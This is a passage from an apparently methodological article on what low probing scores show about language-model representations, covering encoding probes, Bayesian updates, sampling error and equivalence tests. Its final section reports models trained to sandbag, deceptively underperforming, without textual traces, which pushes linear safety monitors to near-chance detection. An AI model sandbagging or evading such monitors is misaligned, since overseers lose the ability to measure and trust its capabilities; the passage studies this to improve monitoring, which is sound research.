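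In *FactoryBench*, the probe for fault type did no better on Qwen3-4B than on an untrained network. Training may have added no information about faults, or it may have added some while making other information harder to read. Subtracting one accuracy from the other can't distinguish these cases. A probe that received both networks' activations would show whether Qwen3-4B adds information about faults beyond what the probe can get from the untrained network. This probe would need more data because its input would be twice as long, and a positive result still wouldn't show whether the prompts required the feature.

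### Predicting activations from features

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how much of a representation a feature accounts for. Shen and colleagues measure this by running the prediction in reverse. Their *encoding probe* takes a set of known features, such as the speaker, the speech sounds and the acoustics of a recording, and predicts the activations by linear regression. Its error is the unexplained variance,

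UV = SS_res / SS_tot

which is the squared error of the predictions divided by the total variation in the activations. They then leave out one feature and fit the regression again. The increase in UV is that feature's contribution beyond all the others, so a feature gets no credit for merely being correlated with another one.

In the top layers of the speaker model, leaving out the speaker raised the unexplained variance to nearly 1, while leaving out the speech sounds barely changed it. An ordinary probe could still read speech sounds from the same layers. The transcription model showed a milder version of the opposite pattern: a probe could read the speaker above the baseline, but the speaker contributed very little. Training on one task had reduced the other feature to a small share of the activations without erasing it. A less sensitive probe might miss a feature with so small a share,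 so a null result may reflect the probe's lack of sensitivity.

A feature's small contribution isn't evidence that the model doesn't use it. Lampinen and colleagues' networks output the hard feature with perfect accuracy, although it accounted for little of the variation. Shen and colleagues caution that a feature's contribution depends on how many numbers describe it, so rankings of features are approximate.

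Like a linear probe, the encoding probe fails to detect the feature in the two-bit example. Knowing whether a and b differ doesn't help predict the value of either bit, so the feature predicts none of the variation in the activations (a, b) and its contribution is zero, even though the activations determine it completely.

### How much evidence a model needs to use a feature

The designs above compare networks after training. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, instead measured how hard a feature was to extract before fine-tuning, and then how much evidence the model needed before it relied on that feature.

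Each of their tasks had a target feature t that always predicted the right label and a spurious feature s that usually did. They varied the share of training examples in which s appeared without t, because only these examples show that s is unreliable. To measure how hard a feature was to extract, they used its *minimum description length* (MDL), which Voita and Titov introduced to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). This is the number of bits needed to send the feature's labels to someone who already has the model's activations. A feature that a probe learns quickly and accurately has a low MDL, so the ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) is high when the target feature is easier to extract than the spurious one.

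In the first experiment, a small recurrent network read sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was whether a 2 appeared. When the target was whether a 1 appeared, the ratio was 1.259 and the network learned the right rule with almost no evidence against the spurious feature. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was 0.001 and the network failed to learn the rule even with strong evidence.

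Lovering and colleagues tested pretrained language models on 20 pairs of features, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject (the target) and whether the noun just before the verb is singular (the spurious feature). When the target was much harder to extract, BERT and T5 needed far more counterexamples, but with enough of them they made few errors. The rank correlation between the ratio of the two features' extractability and average performance was 0.79 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, but only 0.14 for a recurrent network with pretrained word vectors. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models that learn from rewards.

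So if a probe reads a feature poorly before fine-tuning, the model may still learn to rely on it when the task requires it. How likely this is depends partly on the competing feature, since the ratio of the two features' difficulties predicted performance better than either difficulty alone. An easy feature that predicts the label most of the time can keep a model from learning to use a harder one that always predicts it, even if a probe could read the harder one before fine-tuning.

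These experiments varied how much the training data discouraged the alternative. They didn't vary whether the target was relevant, because it predicted the label perfectly in all of them. Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown that extractability causes the difference, and other properties of the features might explain it.

A similar experiment could show whether the invented sentiment model kept more information about number than the probe detected at 54% accuracy. The researcher could fine-tune both the sentiment model and the untrained network on the verb task with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. If the sentiment model learned the task from far fewer examples than the untrained network, it must have kept something useful that the probe missed. That might be number itself, or general knowledge of English that makes number quick to relearn. Comparing how fast the model learns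 other grammatical features, including some that the probe could still detect, would help distinguish these explanations.

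## How strongly a low score counts against a feature

Researchers disagree about how far a low probing score should lower their confidence that a model has a feature. Much of the apparent conflict between three published positions comes from using the same words for information the model uses, information a probe can read, and information in the mathematical sense.

### Three views of a failed probe

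Ravichander and colleagues write that a negative result "can be more meaningful than a positive one" for judging whether a model needs a feature for its task. Their networks encoded tense and a stray letter c without needing either, so a high score is weak evidence of need. A low score at least suggests that the model does its task without the feature. They see a similar asymmetry when researchers suppress a feature. If the model stays accurate, it doesn't need the feature, but a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the feature matters.

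In the philosophy paper *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) asks instead whether the activations contain the information. Yetman treats a simple probe's success as good evidence that they do, but its failure as "poor evidence" that they don't. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but the child's failure doesn't show that the adult would fail. If every probe a researcher tries fails, however, Yetman considers that "strong (though defeasible)" evidence that the information is missing.

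Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is never the reason for a low probing score. Their theorem implies that a decoder-only model's last vector almost surely determines every feature the prompt determines.

A researcher could accept a version of all three views. A low score for grammatical number might make it unlikely that a model uses number, and fairly unlikely that any ordinary probe could read it, without giving any reason to think the mutual information between the model's representations and number is lower.

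Yetman's argument still conflicts with Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem. Yetman defines carrying information as having mutual information above zero, which the theorem all but guarantees for these features. On that definition, the failure of every probe would be strong evidence that the system carries no information about the feature, which is almost certainly false. The argument works better with usable information instead of mutual information. Yetman's account already includes a similar but separate condition that the system must be able to exploit the information in its behaviour.

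Yetman also infers that if every probe has failed on a network, the network is probably relying on something like a look-up table. That is plausible if the network behaves as though it tracks the feature. If it doesn't, a simpler explanation is that its task never required the feature.

Several failed probes are weaker evidence against a feature if they could all have failed for the same reason. Suppose each of five probes has a 30% chance of missing an encoded feature. If their failures are independent, all five will miss it only about 0.2% of the time. But if the researcher has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong token, and every probe reads that token, all five will miss it at least 10% of the time. Five failed linear probes at one token are therefore much weaker evidence than five failed probes that differ in form, layer and token.

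### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a low score should change a researcher's mind about three hypotheses for one layer and token: the feature is encoded and the model uses it, it is encoded but the model doesn't use it, or it is not encoded. For this calculation, "encoded" has to mean that some probe of reasonable size could read the feature with enough data. If "encoded" had its mathematical sense instead, the third hypothesis would have a prior probability near zero for any feature the prompt determines, and no probing score could raise it much.

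The probability of each hypothesis after a low score is

P(hypothesis | low score) = P(hypothesis) × P(low score | hypothesis) / P(low score)

The numbers in the table are invented, and the three hypotheses start equally likely. The probe rarely misses a feature that the model uses, misses half of the features that the model encodes but doesn't use, and wrongly detects an absent feature 5% of the time. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a probe that also finds 90% of encoded but unused features, as controls have shown.

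| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of a low score | After | Chance of a low score, better probe | After, better probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded and used | 33% | 0.10 | 6% | 0.10 | 9% |
| Encoded but unused | 33% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.10 | 9% |
| Not encoded | 33% | 0.95 | 61% | 0.95 | 83% |

A low score from the first probe counts more against the model using the feature than against the feature being encoded. It lowers the probability of use from 33% to 6% and the probability of encoding from 67% to 39%. A low score is about seven times as likely when the model doesn't use the feature as when it does, but only about three times as likely when the feature isn't encoded as when it is.

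The pattern is reversed for a high score, which is 14 times as likely when the model encodes the feature as when it doesn't, but only about three times as likely when the model uses the feature as when it doesn't. So Ravichander and colleagues can be right that a low score is more informative about use, and Yetman can be right that a high score is more informative about encoding, even for the same probe.

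The better probe raises the probability that the feature isn't encoded from 61% to 83%. It also slightly raises the probability that the model uses the feature, from 6% to 9%, because probability shifts to both hypotheses from "encoded but unused", which no longer explains a low score well.

Equal starting probabilities are rarely realistic. Earlier experiments suggest that a network probably still encodes an easy feature that the task doesn't need. If a researcher starts at 30% for used, 60% for encoded but unused and 10% for not encoded, a low score from the first probe raises "encoded but unused" to 71%. For a hard feature that the task doesn't need, a researcher might start at 5%, 15% and 80%. The same low score then raises the probability that the feature isn't encoded from 80% to 90%, but most of that confidence comes from the starting estimate.

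Good performance on a task that requires the feature can outweigh a failed probe. If performance had already made it 98% likely that the model uses the feature, with 1% for each of the two alternatives, a low score would reduce that 98% only to 87%. OthelloGPT almost never predicted an illegal move, so it was in roughly this position when the first linear probes scored poorly.

"Not encoded" covers both a model that can't compute the feature and one whose task didn't require it. A probe is equally likely to score low in both cases, so the score doesn't change their relative probabilities. If a researcher initially thought the two were equally likely, the 83% probability of "not encoded" after a low score from the better probe would split into about 41% for each.

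### What behaviour adds

Testing the model's behaviour can give evidence about whether it uses a feature, but doesn't help determine whether an unused feature is encoded. Suppose researchers change the feature in the input without changing the right answer, and the model's output stays the same. Suppose also that this result has a 20% chance of occurring if the model uses the feature and a 95% chance if it doesn't, whether or not the feature is encoded. Adding this result to the first probe's lowers the probability of use from 6% to about 1%. The probability of "encoded but unused" rises to 34% and that of "not encoded" to 65%, so the second is still about 1.9 times as likely as the first.

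A model that encodes a feature but doesn't use it gives the same answers as one that never encoded it, so the answers can't show whether the feature is encoded. Yetman makes a similar point about failure with the example of a driver who fails to collect her children from school. She may have had no map, or the roads may have been closed even though her map was perfect.

In practice, behaviour may separate the two hypotheses slightly, because an encoded feature can affect a part of the output that the researcher wasn't measuring. Ferrara found this in the study where models were asked whether their own computation had been altered. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, so its answers didn't distinguish real alterations from sham ones (AUC 0.500). But it stated lower confidence after real alterations, and this distinguished them from sham ones with an AUC of 0.647.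 A researcher who recorded only the yes-or-no answers would have concluded that the alterations didn't affect the model's reports.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes standards of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves. Under these standards, when an intervention has no effect, the only conclusion allowed is "not established".

### Sampling error

So far, "low score" has meant a score near chance, but a finite test can't locate a probe's true accuracy exactly. With 500 balanced test items, a probe that guesses has a standard error of

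√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. If it scores 52%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47.6% to 56.4%. The result is compatible with guessing, but also with a true accuracy of about 56%.

How strongly a score of 52% supports chance accuracy (50%) therefore depends on the alternative. By the binomial formula, this score is about 470 times as likely if the true accuracy is 50% as if it is 60%, but only 3.4 times as likely as if it is 56%. It is equally likely at 50% and 54%, so it doesn't favor either. A low score can thus be strong evidence against a clear signal without being evidence against a faint one, which matters because an unneeded feature may survive only faintly.

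Bayes factors make the same kind of comparison, usually averaging over a range of possible alternatives. *Distinct neural representations of perceptual and numerical absence in the human brain* uses them because its ordinary significance tests couldn't provide evidence that decoding was at chance. The study also lets accuracies slightly above theoretical chance count as evidence for no effect, since decoders of brain recordings often score slightly above or below chance when there is no effect.

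The formula for the standard error assumes independent test items. Five hundred sentences built from 50 templates provide less evidence than 500 unrelated sentences, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Related items can also change the accuracy expected from guessing. *Before the Choice* at first counted a success only when its probe was right about both prompts in a pair, and assumed that guessing would achieve this 25% of the time. But the right answer always switched between the two prompts, so a decoder that also switched its answer, but assigned the two answers at random, would be right about both prompts half the time. In a simulation of such decoders, the original test wrongly detected an effect every time. The study replaced it with a test that compared accuracy on single prompts with 50%, which gave false alarms in at most about 2.5% of simulations.

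### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test checks whether a score differs from chance. If it finds no difference, there may be none, or the sample may have been too small to show it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines whether compressed models perform as well as the originals, states that with a small enough evaluation, "nothing is detectable".

An *equivalence test* instead asks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, describe the usual method, known as two one-sided tests:

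1. Choose a lower and an upper bound, so that any effect between them is too small to matter.
2. Test the hypothesis that the true effect is below the lower bound.
3. Test the hypothesis that it is above the upper bound.
4. If the data reject both, conclude that the effect is negligible.

An equivalence test at the usual 5% level gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the equivalence bounds. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends choosing the bounds before seeing the data.

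Suppose a researcher treats any accuracy between 45% and 55% as equivalent to guessing. For a score of 52% on 500 items, the 90% interval runs from 48.3% to 55.7%, which extends past the upper limit, so the result is inconclusive. With 2,000 items, the same score gives an interval from 50.2% to 53.8%. This falls within those limits, so the probe passes the equivalence test. The interval also excludes 50%, so the probe probably does slightly better than guessing. Tomek and colleagues point out that both conclusions can hold when an effect is real but too small to matter.

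A probe whose true accuracy is exactly 50% needs about 860 independent items for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with bounds of 5 points either side. With bounds of 2 points, it needs about 5,350.

Choosing the bounds is harder. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that weakens muscles. If only a change of about 0.3 pH units could explain the weakness, a researcher might set the bounds at 0.1 and reject that explanation if the change falls within them. A probing study could similarly plant the weakest signal that would be of interest and base its bounds on the resulting score. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used equivalence tests to compare linear and nonlinear probes across ten models. It set its margin at 0.03 on a correlation scale, twice the difference it already allowed between the best layers' scores.

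Ferrara reports the tightest margin that the data support instead of choosing one. In 11,216 paired trials, the models' reports distinguished real alterations from sham ones with an AUC no more than 0.15 percentage points above chance. For a probing accuracy of 52% on 500 items, the same method gives an upper limit of 5.7 points above chance. This limit is more informative than "not significant" because readers can decide whether a signal of that size would matter.

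Passing an equivalence test only bounds how well this kind of probe can read a feature, so it wouldn't rule out a feature stored like the one in the two-bit example.

### A null result with working controls

Positive controls don't make up for a small sample. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion and audio, had a clean null result in physiological recordings, although its positive controls had passed. Its researchers then calculated that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual. They recommend reporting this calculation alongside the controls and basing it on the variation in the actual measurements, because assuming an effect size can make the estimate of the required sample wrong by a factor of ten.

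*Before the Choice* did both in the experiment that followed its first failed probe. Gemma-4-31B-it, a Google language model, received the rules of a small network of paths and chose between two routes. On the route it didn't choose, one of two states led to a reward and the other to a dead end. Each pair of prompts swapped the roles of those states without changing the right choice. The probe used the model's last vector before its answer and the vectors for the states' labels to predict which state led to the reward.

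At first, the probe scored 47.9% for the unchosen route, where guessing would give 50%. But it also scored only 39.9% on a positive control, which was to identify the first state on the chosen route from twelve candidates and required 80%. The study therefore treated the null result as inconclusive. With more data and a layer chosen for its score on this control, accuracy on the control rose to 88.6%. Accuracy on a second control, for how the chosen route continued, reached 75.6%. The score for the unchosen route was then 52.1%, with a 95% interval from 48.0% to 55.7%.

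This result is much better evidence than the first one. The interval excludes an accuracy close to the 75.6% for the chosen route, although that control was probably easier because the labels' vectors could contain clues. The interval doesn't exclude a faint signal. A further experiment wouldn't have helped much, because if the true accuracy was about 52%, a new test with some 600 groups of prompts would have detected it only about 35% of the time. The study ended there and reported the feature as "not detected".

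The result also depended on the order of the prompt. In the prompts that gave 52.1%, the labels came before the rules that differed, so the labels' vectors were identical within each pair. When the rules came first, the same kind of probe scored 70.3%. A decoder that read only the labels' vectors scored 44.5%, so the model's last vector seems to have contributed something, though the study found this in an unplanned analysis. The model evidently made the information readable in some form when the rules came first.

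Task relevance could explain the remaining null result. The swap never changed the correct choice, so even if the model had traced the unchosen route to compare rewards, the task didn't require it to keep the name of a state on that route at the last token.

### When the probe is a monitor

Some researchers train probes to detect harmful behaviour while a model is running. A low score means that the probe can't detect the behaviour reliably under the conditions tested, but it doesn't establish whether the model represents the behaviour internally.

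*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (Boxo and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. The text often revealed the behaviour, for instance through the model's written reasoning or an instruction in the system prompt to behave that way. Filtering out this evidence lowered the probes' AUC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

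They also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On these models, the AUC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. Since guessing gives 0.5, the sandbagging monitor lost almost all its advantage over guessing and the bias monitor lost about two thirds.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and sets the monitor to raise a false alarm on 10% of honest runs. If the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width and the monitor has an AUC of 0.89, the estimated chance of sandbagging falls to about 4% when there is no alarm. With an AUC of 0.51, it stays at about 10%. A developer who had tested the monitor only on unfiltered text would therefore be wrongly reassured when it raised no alarm.

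The fall in scores is good evidence that the high scores came largely from the text. A probe can detect a system prompt's request for sandbagging in the activations as it can any other topic, so it can succeed there without detecting anything about what the model is doing. The fall is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent the behaviour.

A probe trained on text with obvious clues may not learn to detect a fainter signal. Its accuracy may then drop when the clues are removed, even if a new probe trained on the filtered text would succeed. A nonlinear probe, or a linear one at another layer or token, might succeed too. The drop alone therefore doesn't show whether the signal is absent or the probe never learned to detect it.

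For the models trained to hide the behaviour, the feature that the monitor looks for may be irrelevant to the task, since training rewards their answers. A model can learn to give wrong answers to certain questions without representing that it is underperforming, and it can learn to give biased answers without representing a general category of bias. An AUC of 0.51 might then mean that these particular models don't encode sandbagging as such, but a model that decided to sandbag to achieve some goal might have to keep track of what it was doing.

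To test for this, researchers could train new probes on models that hide the behaviour and evaluate the probes on others that learned it from different data. They would also need comparison models with the same amount of fine-tuning on harmless behaviour, since a probe might otherwise detect the fine-tuning itself. If the new probes succeeded, the original monitors would have missed a readable signal. If they failed despite having enough data to find a planted signal, it would be more likely that these models don't encode the behaviour in a form such probes can read.
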